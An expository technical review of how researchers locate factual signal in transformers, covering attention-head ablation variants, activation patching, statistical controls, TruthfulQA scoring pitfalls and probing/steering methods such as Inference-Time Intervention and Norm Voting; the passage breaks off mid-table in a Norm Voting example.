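# Which parts of a transformer carry factual signal: evidence from removing attention heads, token positions and input structure

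## Transformer parts, truthfulness tests and three meanings of factual signal

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current language models. It processes text as a sequence of short units and computes, layer by layer, a probability for each unit that could come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights by having the network predict a very large amount of text. The trained network will usually answer the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?" with "Columbia", although no engineer entered that fact.

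To find which parts of a transformer are responsible for correct answers, researchers often remove or disturb one part, ask the same factual questions again and measure how far accuracy falls. A large drop suggests that the part mattered, but not why. The part may have stored the fact itself, carried a signal of whether a statement is true, or passed along a word of the question that the model needed to answer it. How much researchers can conclude from a drop depends on how the network is built and on the questions in the test.

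### How a question becomes an answer

The model splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they do this, but suppose there are eight tokens here: What, is, the, capital, of, South, Carolina and the question mark. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that is the starting point of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. The stream does no computing itself, so at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added.

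A transformer layer has two stages. In the first, attention heads work in parallel, each moving information from some token positions to others. In the second, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, so it can combine "South" and "capital" with "Carolina" only after attention heads have moved information about those words to the position of "Carolina".

The arithmetic of a head is short. Let X be the matrix with one row per token position, each row being the residual stream at that point. The head multiplies X by three learned matrices to get queries Q, keys K and values V. It compares the query at position i with the key at position j by a dot product, divides by the square root of the head's width, and applies softmax, a function that turns a row of scores into positive weights adding up to one. These attention weights form the matrix A. In the notation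 of Ho, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *NoVo*, a method for answering multiple-choice questions from attention heads, the head then computes

C = AV

so that row i of C is a weighted sum of value vectors, c_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. A last matrix, the output projection W_O, brings c_i back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the product to the stream at position i.

In an invented example, a head at the question mark puts weight 0.6 on "Carolina", 0.3 on "capital" and the remaining 0.1 on tokens whose value vectors are practically zero. If the value vectors for "Carolina" and "capital" are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the head's output is (1.2, 0.6). The length of that vector, √(1.44 + 0.36) or about 1.34, is the head norm, from which Ho and colleagues try to read truth. They measure it on C, before the output projection. A determines where a head takes its information from, while V and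 W_O determine what it takes and writes. A head can therefore put most of its weight on a token and still move almost nothing from it, if the value vector there is small.

Textbooks usually say that a layer stacks the outputs of its attention heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results. This gives "removing a head" an exact meaning, which is dropping one term from a sum. Removing a head also changes the input to every later layer. Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two layers and left out MLP layers, which they had found much harder to understand. Full-sized models have the same additive structure, but their individual heads may not be as easy to explain.

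Language models of this kind are causal, which means that no position can draw on a later one. A mask sets the forbidden attention weights to zero and leaves A lower triangular:

- at "What", the head can use only "What";
- at "South", it can use the first six tokens but not "Carolina";
- at the question mark, it can use all eight.

The last position is the only one with access to the whole sequence, and the model's answer is computed there. A final matrix turns that position's residual stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "Columbia" gets the highest probability. Ho and colleagues take their head norms at the final position because the end token attends to the entire sequence, so they don't need to know where the factual claim appears.

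A head doesn't necessarily use every position it can read. A head at the last position may give "South" no weight, and the model may still answer correctly because an earlier head copied "South" into the stream at "Carolina". Information often travels through such relays, so experiments that block a single token position must account for them. A token's embedding also affects the output scores directly. Elhage and colleagues point out that this direct path can express only which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack", so a completion can look knowledgeable while using very little of the network.

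### What the tests measure

Much of the work on truth inside language models reports accuracy on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, whose design affects what an ablation can reveal. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. They chose questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They were targeting "imitative falsehoods", false statements that are likely in the training text, which a model may produce because it has learned to imitate that text well. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis, but the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens.

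For the first part of the set, Lin and colleagues tried their questions on the largest GPT-3 model and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. This filtering lowers GPT-3's score, and the model might have failed some questions because of odd phrasing rather than a misconception. Lin and colleagues checked for these effects in three ways. Other model families, which were not used for filtering, also became less truthful as they grew. Paraphrasing the questions did not change the scores substantially. And when they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. "What is the capital of South Carolina?" is also a trivia question. No widespread myth competes with "Columbia", so a correct answer shows that a model can recall the fact, but little about how it would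 answer the question about knuckles.

In 2021 the best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. With its default prompt, the same model was truthful on only 20% of questions. But the truthfulness prompt raised the share of answers that were both true and informative only from 18% to 21%, so most of the gain came from the model saying less. A truthfulness score for free-form answers can therefore change a lot even when the model has the same facts available.

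Multiple-choice scoring closes that exit. In the version known as MC1, each question comes with exactly one correct answer and several wrong ones. The tester feeds the model the question followed by each answer in turn, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Here is an item with real wording for the first two answers, an invented third, and invented totals:

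| Answer | Status | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. | True | −14.2 |
| If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis. | False | −11.9 |
| Your fingers will slowly grow longer. | False | −16.5 |

The arthritis answer beats the true one by 2.3, which makes it about ten times as probable, so the model scores zero on the item. Suppose an ablation raises the true answer to −12.0. MC1 stays at zero despite this large shift towards the truth, though a further rise of 0.2 would make the item fully correct. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines the companion score, MC2, as the share of total probability that falls on the true answers. On these three answers, the ablation would raise that share from 9% to 47%. Lin and colleagues used this kind of share for their own multiple-choice task. MC1 is easy to interpret, but it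 changes only when the true answer overtakes the highest-scoring false answer or falls behind it. With 817 questions, each flipped item moves the score by about 0.12 percentage points.

The log-probability also covers every token of an answer, including those that don't state the fact. An answer can score lower than another because it is long or unusually worded, even if the network gives high probability to the tokens that state the fact.

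Many testers have since switched to showing the model all the options at once and having it name a letter. According to *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), all 817 items in the single-answer form of TruthfulQA it used list the correct option first, so a program that always picks the first letter gets a perfect score. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found that storing the weights of eight small models at a coarser 4-bit precision significantly changed how often each of them chose the first-listed option. On unshuffled TruthfulQA, such a shift would look like a change in truthfulness, and there is no obvious reason why ablation could not cause one too. An easy remedy is to randomize the order of the options and balance the position of the right answer, as Kim (2026)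 did when testing 22 models in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*.

TruthfulQA no longer challenges the strongest models. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, introduced a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question and judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested, was probably close to human level. Much stronger models have come out since. Larger models also no longer do worse than smaller ones, even when they are trained only to predict text. Scores vary widely among smaller open models. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports MC1 scores on 238 items of 52% to 79% for the Gemma 4 models it tested, and 98% to 100% for Phi-4-Reasoning and the Qwen3 models. Because of the problem just described, a near-perfect score is evidence of truthfulness only if the options were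 shuffled.

Most of this research uses open models of modest size rather than frontier models, because ablation requires access to a model's internals. Ho and colleagues used four models with about seven billion parameters, whose ordinary MC1 scores ranged from 28% for Llama 2 to 54% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The benchmark is still hard for models like these, although some answers can be guessed from its wording. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree can in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions.

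Two other kinds of test are common, and they make different demands on the network.

| Test | What the model receives | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "The capital of South Carolina is" | The probability of "Columbia" and of other next words |
| True and false statements | "Columbia is the capital of South Carolina", or the same sentence with "Charleston" | The model's verdict, or its internal state, on the two sentences |
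| MC1 | A question followed by each candidate answer in turn | The total log-probability of each answer |

In a recall test, the answer isn't in the input, so the model has to produce it from its weights. With true and false statements, the answer is already in the input, and the model only has to respond differently to the two kinds. MC1 also supplies the answers, but its wrong answers are falsehoods that people often repeat. Removing an MLP layer that supplies "Columbia" might ruin recall of state capitals but barely change the TruthfulQA score. An ablation result therefore shows only whether a component matters for the kind of accuracy being tested.

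### Stored, readable and used

Factual signal, broadly, is any information inside a model that bears on whether a statement or answer is true. The term covers three kinds of signal, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A stored signal is a factual association held in the weights. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, so the model still stores the link between South Carolina and Columbia while it translates a recipe. During the translation, the signal is not readable, because the link leaves no trace in the activations (the numbers the network computes for a particular input). It is also not used, because deleting the link would not change the translation.

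A readable signal is a pattern in the activations from which an outside observer can tell true from false. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to make that distinction. For an example of a signal that is only readable, suppose a prompt says that the capital of Vell, an invented country, is Tor. The next sentence either repeats this or names another city, and the prompt then asks how many words that sentence had. The weights contain nothing about Vell, but a probe might still detect whether the second sentence agrees with the first if some head routinely compares them. The model's word count would be the same either way.

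Probes can also succeed for the wrong reasons. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the frozen representations of nine models, using TruthfulQA answers. They then tested the classifiers on new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and length typical of true ones. Five of the nine scored below 50%, worse than guessing, because they had largely learned to detect style.

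A used signal is information whose removal or replacement changes the model's answer. Ablation tests for it by replacing a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input, and measuring how the answers change. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, such as from a question about Georgia into the question about South Carolina, to see whether the output changes accordingly.

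In a question about the capital of South Carolina, the model uses the word "South", but that signal comes from the prompt and isn't stored in the weights. If we block information from leaving the word's position, the model may well answer "Raleigh", the capital of North Carolina. A probe on the question's tokens also can't read whether a proposed answer is true, because the causal mask prevents activations over the question from depending on later tokens. Those activations are identical whether the next word is "Columbia" or "Charleston". Truth becomes readable, if at all, only from the first token of the answer onwards. If accuracy collapses when "South" is blocked, that shows the model needs the word, but it doesn't show that truth is encoded at that position.

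The three meanings probably coincide much of the time in ordinary operation. When a model answers the question about South Carolina, it retrieves an association from its weights, the association appears in the residual stream, where a probe could detect it, and the output depends on it. TruthfulQA's questions can involve one without the others. Evans and colleagues say that a good score takes both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation", and that training after the text-prediction stage appears to improve the second considerably. A model could hold the correct fact about knuckles and still give arthritis the higher probability, because people write about arthritis more often. Its output would then look the same as that of a model that lacked the fact. Lin and colleagues conceded in 2021 that interpretability research could not yet systematically determine whether a model "knows"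 an answer it fails to give.

The results of Ho and colleagues may contain a real example. Their method uses 30 sample questions to find heads whose norm tends to be largest, or smallest, on the correct answer, then combines those heads' votes to answer new questions. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 53.86% on MC1 using its own log-probabilities and 78.09% using the vote, a difference of nearly 200 of the benchmark's 817 questions. One possible explanation is that the model computed the right answer in all these cases and failed to use it. Ho and colleagues lean towards this view, suggesting that scoring by likelihood can favour fluent answers over factual ones.

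The gap also has less dramatic possible explanations. The heads may push the model towards the true answer but be outweighed by the familiarity of the false one, in which case the model uses the signal but still answers wrongly. Or their norms may respond partly to wording that happens to accompany correct answers, which would make the signal less about truth than it seems. Testing the first explanation requires removing the heads from the model itself and checking whether its own answers get worse. Rewording the answers would test the second.

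## How a component is removed and its effect measured

When researchers drop a head's term from the sum in the residual stream, something has to take its place, even if it is only a row of zeros, and the result can depend on what it is. Let a(x) be the vector that a head adds to the stream at one token position for input x. An ablation overwrites a(x) and lets all later layers run on the altered stream. Its effect is the drop in a score such as accuracy:

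Δ = score of the intact model − score of the ablated model

### What goes in the head's place

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in models trained for step-by-step reasoning, split a head's output into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over a reference set of inputs, and δ(x) is the difference between its output for input x and that average. The three most common ablations differ in how they treat these two terms.

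| Ablation | What replaces a(x) | What remains of the head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | μ | The constant part |
| Resample | a(x′) = μ + δ(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random | The constant part, with a deviation that belongs to the wrong input |

Zero ablation removes both the mean μ and the deviation δ from a head's output, while mean ablation removes only δ. Suppose the output is a single number, 5.3 when the answer in the prompt is true and 4.7 when it is false, and the reference set has equally many of each. Then μ is 5 and δ is +0.3 or −0.3. Only δ carries information about truth, so mean ablation removes that information and nothing else. Zero ablation also removes the 5, which later layers may rely on as a fixed offset. If accuracy collapses after zero ablation, the loss of this offset may be the whole reason.

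These interventions make changes of unequal size. If σ² is the variance of δ, the average squared size of the change is σ² for mean ablation, 2σ² for resample ablation and μ² + σ² for zero ablation. In the example, these values are 0.09, 0.18 and 25.09.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning as an activation value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zero ablation can make an irrelevant component look important. All components read from the same stream, so zeroing the irrelevant one can give a later, relevant component inputs outside the range it received in training.

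Mean ablation has a weakness too, because its result depends on the reference set. If a researcher averaged the output of the head above over true statements only, μ would be 5.3, and the ablation would write the value for "true" on every input. The reference set also determines which contributions count as constant. Suppose a head helps the model recognize that a question calls for the name of a city. In a test made up entirely of questions about capitals, that contribution is the same every time, so mean ablation keeps it and zero ablation removes it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that, in a task where the model has to supply a person's name, zero ablation suits researchers who want to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits those who take that mechanism for granted.

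### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the real output carried. Spoofing is harm from the replacement itself, which may lead later layers to treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike any training input. Only deletion tells us how much the model relied on the component. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least harm:

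a* = the constant a that minimizes the average of L(M(x; a), M(x))

M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M(x; a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. Gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, finds the constant a* that minimizes the average of L over inputs. No replacement chosen independently of x can do less damage on average. Zero and mean ablation each insert one particular constant, so they can at best tie with a*. Resample ablation inserts a randomly drawn constant, so its expected damage is an average over constants that each do at least as much damage as a*.

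Li and Janson measured spoofing by ablating attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small (2019) on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. This means that about nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect on this task was spoofing.

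L compares the ablated model with the intact one, not with the correct answer. This makes sense for explaining what a model does but is awkward for research on truth. If an ablation stopped a model from naming arthritis when asked the question about knuckles, the improvement would count as damage under L. Li and Janson mention the common alternative of scoring against correct labels, which fits TruthfulQA better.

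### The case for zero ablation

Despite these objections, zero ablation remains common, and it can give similar results to mean ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B it had found most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance dropped by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well within the spread between runs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed whole groups of heads and MLP layers from five models on six tasks, and the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97.

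Both results concern very important groups. The choice of replacement seems to matter more when researchers rank single components. Li and Janson compared several methods with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a nearly identical prompt with different names and so changes little besides the information of interest. The ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of 0.590 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

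Park and colleagues defend zero ablation on different grounds. They wanted to know how a model's scores change when a group of heads is switched off completely, and they describe their intervention as a deliberately aggressive removal test. Mean ablation was hard to apply to their open-ended mathematics problems because the prompts differed in length, meaning and stage of reasoning, which left no natural reference set. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), they mean-ablated two sets of five heads, one that had emerged with reasoning training and one from the original base model. Each ablation lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, which did little to distinguish the two sets.

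This reasonably defends the question they ask, but the pilot only weakly supports the method. The two sets of heads may matter equally on those problems, in which case a method that separates them more sharply is less accurate. In the main experiment, zero ablation did separate them on AMC, though in the unexpected direction. Removing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, and removing the base-model heads lowered it to 53.0.

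In the same experiment, Park and colleagues also zeroed a group of heads they had identified using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that tests factual knowledge. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, scores on all four benchmarks fell to exactly zero. One of the four, GPQA, is a multiple-choice science test on which even guessing earns points, so a zero suggests that the model no longer produced usable answers. The zeros are therefore not good evidence that mathematics depends on trivia. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the TriviaQA heads raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics exam, from 40.0 to 50.0. Removing the reasoning heads also raised it, to 53.3. Park and colleagues read a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal", and leave resample and optimal ablation to later work.

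### Copying activations between prompts

Ablation takes something out of a run without controlling closely what else goes with it. Activation patching gives more control, because the replacement comes from a second prompt that the researcher has chosen. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Call the first clean and the second corrupted. The researcher copies a selected activation from one run into the other and checks what happens to the scores of "Rome" and "Paris". The copying can go in either direction:

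- To restore, insert a clean activation into the corrupted run. If "Rome" comes back, that activation was sufficient to bring back the answer.
- To corrupt, insert a corrupted activation into the clean run. If "Rome" disappears, the original activation was necessary for the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising. Resample ablation is noising with a source prompt drawn at random.

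Patching can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so a component that represents the language, or the fact that a place name should follow, has the same output in both runs, and copying it changes nothing. If the second prompt were the Italian for "The Colosseum is in", patching would instead find where the model represents the language. How researchers corrupt the prompt also affects the results when they trace where facts are stored.

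The two directions often give different results, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two imaginary circuits. In each, components A and B feed into component C, which produces the answer.

| Circuit | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| C needs either A or B | The answer returns | No effect, because B still works |

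If one head brings "South" to the position of "Carolina" and an MLP layer there retrieves "Columbia" from the combination, the answer depends on both, so corrupting either one shows that it matters. But if two heads each carry "Columbia" to the last position and one would be enough, corrupting or ablating either leaves the answer intact. A researcher who tests one head at a time will then conclude that neither matters. Some heads take on this duplicate role only after another head has been disabled, which is one form of self-repair.

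Sufficiency is also easy to overstate. In another imaginary circuit, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output brings back "Prize". But that output was computed in a clean run, after the head had copied "Nobel", so the experiment doesn't show that the neuron would work without the head. Similarly, restoring an MLP's output may bring back "Rome" even if that layer doesn't store the fact.

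Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, but suitable pairs of prompts are hard to find for research on truth. "Columbia is the capital of South Carolina" and the same sentence with "Charleston" differ only in the city, but a patch between them carries the city's identity along with any signal of truth. TruthfulQA answers are harder to pair because the true and false answers to a question usually differ in length and wording, so their positions don't line up. Li and Janson make the more general point that counterfactual prompts work well for toy tasks but may be impossible to construct for broader behaviours.

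### Removing the wrong thing

All of this assumes that the code removes the intended head. Elhage and colleagues showed that each head has its own slice of the output projection W_O, so the code has to remove only what passes through that head's slice, which is easy to get wrong.

Suppose two heads have outputs before W_O that are single numbers, 2 and 1, and W_O has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Head 1 contributes 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2) and head 2 contributes 1 × (1, −1) = (1, −1). The attention block adds their sum, (3, 1), to the residual stream.

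To remove head 1, the researcher sets that head's output, 2, to zero before the multiplication by W_O. This leaves (1, −1), the exact contribution of head 2. Zeroing the first channel of the block's finished output, which may seem to belong to head 1, instead leaves (0, 1). This isn't the output of either head, because zeroing the channel deletes the 2 from head 1 and the 1 from head 2 but keeps the 2 that head 1 added to the second channel.

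Researchers usually intervene in a network by attaching a hook, a short function that runs when the computation reaches a certain module and can change the numbers passing through. To remove a single head, the hook belongs on the input of the output projection, W_O. It is easy to attach it to the output of the attention module by mistake, because that module seems the natural place. But that output has already been through W_O, which combines the heads. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring head norms before W_O.

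Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the faulty version in existing code that nobody had audited, and compared it with the correct version on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The model had to copy a word. The prompt gave four common words and a full stop, then repeated the first three, and the model should have produced the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads both ways and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The two sets of results were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap.

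A faulty hook is hard to notice because it still changes the model's outputs and produces a normal-looking ranking with a clear top five. To catch such faults, Huang runs automatic tests before the experiment. They check that the hook zeroes the requested head's slice and nothing else, and that the model's original output returns once the hook is removed.

### When the score can't move

Huang's two tasks also show how accuracy can hide an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% at adding two numbers between 1 and 20, so no ablation could lower its score. On the other task, it copied the right word in 99.5% of 200 cases. Severe damage would reduce that score, but the probability of the right word can fall considerably while the model still ranks it first.

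Log-probability can show an effect on both tasks even when accuracy doesn't change. Huang reports it in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, and a loss of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. The average was −0.83 for copying, which corresponds to a probability of about 44% for the right word, and −7.44 for addition, or about 0.06%. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability on copying by an average of 0.412 nats. That would reduce 44% to about 29%, but accuracy wouldn't change as long as every other word stayed below 29%. Huang's figures imply that removing the same heads lowered the log-probability on addition by about 0.27 nats, while accuracy was already zero and couldn't fall.

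Heimersheim and Nanda have a broader objection to accuracy, which is that a correct answer usually depends on many components that each contribute a little. Accuracy changes only when the answer crosses a threshold, so the component that happens to push it across appears to have the whole effect, and others that contribute just as much appear to have none. Probability changes more smoothly but still unevenly. Adding 2 to a token's logit, its raw score before the softmax, may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They most trust the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer.

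For MC1, the nearest equivalent is the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the highest-scoring false answer. In the earlier knuckles item, the imagined ablation that left MC1 at zero raised this margin from −2.3 to −0.1.

A margin can also improve without the true answer becoming more likely. A cruder ablation might lower the true answer to −18.0 and the arthritis answer to −17.0. The margin would improve from −2.3 to −1.0, although the model would assign both sentences much lower probabilities than before. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this kind of false positive, which arises because a broken model spreads its probability more evenly, so the answer it favoured loses the most. They advise checking the two answers separately.

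Guessing gives a score of about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. Llama 2's ordinary MC1 score of 28% is already close to that, so an ablation could destroy most of what the model uses to answer and still lower the score by only a few points.

### Which control answers which objection

A drop in a suitable score, after a correct removal, still has several explanations. Each calls for its own control.

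| Objection | Control |
|---|---|
| The code removed something other than the head | A test that only that head's slice changes, before W_O |
| The harm came from an unnatural activation | The same experiment with mean, resample or optimal ablation |
| Removing any heads would have done this | Random sets of the same size |
| Any heads in those layers would have done this | Random sets from the same layers |
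| The heads came out on top by luck | Selection on one set of questions, measurement on another |
| The score had no room to fall, or hid a small effect | Log-probability or a margin |
| The heads matter for every task | The same ablation on other tasks the model can do |

Huang's experiment covers most of this list. Huang used half of the 200 copying examples only to select the five heads and the other half only to measure their effect. All 144 heads ranked nearly the same in both halves, with a correlation of 0.974. Huang compared the five heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and with another 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer but none of the original five. Matching by layer mattered because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where any damage passes through most of the network. The average effect was 0.029 nats for the random sets and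 0.051 for the layer-matched sets, compared with 0.412 for the selected heads. None of the 2,000 sets had an effect that large.

Each of these numbers is the average effect of removing one head at a time. Huang didn't remove the five heads together, so the result doesn't show how much their effects overlap.

Many studies use far fewer random draws. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares its chosen heads with five random selections. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026), which measures its ablations on 500 held-out items, also averages over five. Five draws are enough to estimate roughly how much damage removing random heads does, but not how often it would do as much damage as removing the chosen heads. Huang calculates the p-value as (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random draws and k is the number that do at least as much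 damage as the chosen heads. The lowest possible p-value is therefore about 0.001 with 1,000 draws and 1/6 with five.

Even a thorough comparison with random sets may prove little. Most random sets consist largely of parts that do little for any task, so a group that the model needs for everything will beat them easily. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses the term "partial necessity" for the finding that removing a circuit, a group of connected components thought to perform a task, does more damage than removing a random one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. All 75 beat every random set, so the comparison can't distinguish the circuits that are good explanations from those that are mediocre.

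Task specificity, measured as the damage to copying minus the damage to addition, is a harder test, and Huang's GPT-2 heads didn't clearly pass it. The difference was 0.139 nats for the selected heads and 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run, with 500 examples per task, and to reporting it whatever the outcome. In that run, the selected heads' advantage over both kinds of random set held up (p = 0.001 for each), but the specificity measure fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). On DistilGPT2, specificity was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). Huang therefore claims a replicated effect for the GPT-2 heads but does not claim that they have a special role in copying.

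Addition may have been a poor control task, because GPT-2 small can't add and so had no skill to damage. Huang tried no other control task. Huang also used zero ablation throughout, so some of the effect may be spoofing.

Li and Subramani ran the specificity test on tasks their models could do better than chance, including addition, logic and school science questions. They selected each task's components using 1,000 examples and measured the effect of removing them on 200 others. For comparison, they removed random sets of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLP layers. For most tasks, removing the selected components hurt performance more than removing the random sets. They then removed the components selected for one task and tested the model on another. On average, removing a task's own components hurt performance on it only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's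 components with one selection method, and 5.4 points more with a second. The selected groups overlapped heavily and contained many MLP layers, so single attention heads could still be more specialized than these averages suggest.

They did find one clear case of a task-specific effect. When they removed only the components that belonged to the addition group and not to another task's group, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A claim that certain heads carry factual signal needs this kind of contrast. A suitable control task would use the same questions and format but not depend on truth, such as asking the model which of the listed answers mentions a part of the body. If removing the heads lowers accuracy on the control task just as much, they probably help the model read the question or compare the options, though they may also carry factual signal.

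## Attention heads from which truth can be read

To find heads that may matter for truth, researchers usually start with a readout. They record every head's output on true and false answers and keep the heads whose output best separates the two. The model may not use a signal that a researcher can read, so researchers still need ablation to test whether these heads matter.

### Probing heads, then steering them

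Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, set the pattern for this work with LLaMA-7B, an early open model with 1,024 attention heads. They split TruthfulQA into 5,918 pairs, each consisting of a question and one answer labelled true or false. They fed the pairs to the model and recorded every head's output at the last token, before the output projection W_O. Then they trained one probe per head on four fifths of the pairs:

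p = sigmoid(θ · c)

Here c is the head's output and θ is a learned direction. The sigmoid turns their dot product into a probability that the answer is true.

On the remaining pairs, the probes for many heads did no better than chance. The best one, for the 18th head in the 14th layer, classified 83.3% correctly. TruthfulQA has an average of 4.1 false answers per question and 3.2 true ones, so calling every answer false would be right about 56% of the time. Li and colleagues also used the same held-out pairs to find the best head and to report its accuracy. Both details make the 83.3% look slightly better than it is, but neither comes close to explaining accuracy that high.

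Li and colleagues then trained a second probe on the same head, requiring its direction to be at right angles to the first. The second probe still beat chance, and they conclude that truth occupies several dimensions of the head's output. Alternatively, the output may contain several features that tend to accompany true answers, such as a negation or a cautious phrase, each with its own direction. The classifiers that Namjoo and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA relied heavily on such cues.

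Li and colleagues then tested whether changing these activations would change the model's answers. They took the 48 heads with the highest probe accuracy and, at every token the model generated, replaced each head's output c with

c + ασd

The direction d runs from the head's average output on false answers to its average on true ones. σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along d, and α sets the strength of the push. A push in a random direction served as a comparison.

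| LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA | Truthful (%) | Truthful × informative (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 31.6 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Random direction | 32.3 | 31.2 | 25.8 |
| Truthful direction | 45.1 | 42.3 | 28.8 |

Steering in a random direction had almost no effect, so later layers must respond to something particular about the truthful direction, which the probe alone could not have shown. But the added vector is the same for every question and answer, so it contains no information about which answer is true. Li and colleagues note that it can be stored in the model's bias terms. If we split a head's output into its average μ and its deviation δ, as in the account of mean ablation, steering shifts μ, while any information about whether a particular answer is true is in δ.

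The scores are consistent with a general shift towards caution or scepticism. Steering raised the share of truthful free-form answers by 13.5 points but multiple-choice accuracy by only 3.1 points, or about 25 of the 817 questions. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%, while multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. Evasiveness can't be the whole explanation, because the combined score for truthful and informative answers also rose, and the same vectors improved accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 points. The experiment shows that the model can be pushed along this direction, but not whether it ordinarily relies on what these heads compute about each answer.

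### Norm Voting

A probe learns a direction from labelled answers. Ho and colleagues ignore direction and use only the length of each head's output, the head norm. Their method, Norm Voting or NoVo, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 and works as follows:

1. Take 30 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Feed the model each question with each candidate answer in turn, and record every head's norm at the last token.
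2. For each head, make two guesses per question: the answer with the highest norm and the answer with the lowest.
3. Count how often each kind of guess is right, and assign the head whichever direction did better.
4. Keep the heads whose accuracy reaches the 85th percentile. These are the voters.
5. On a new question, let each voter pick the answer with the highest or lowest norm, according to its direction. The answer with the most votes wins.

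Here is an invented vote on the question about cracking your knuckles, with norms in the range that Ho and colleagues usually observe:

| Voter | Direction | Nothing happens (true) | Arthritis | Longer fingers | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | Nothing happens |
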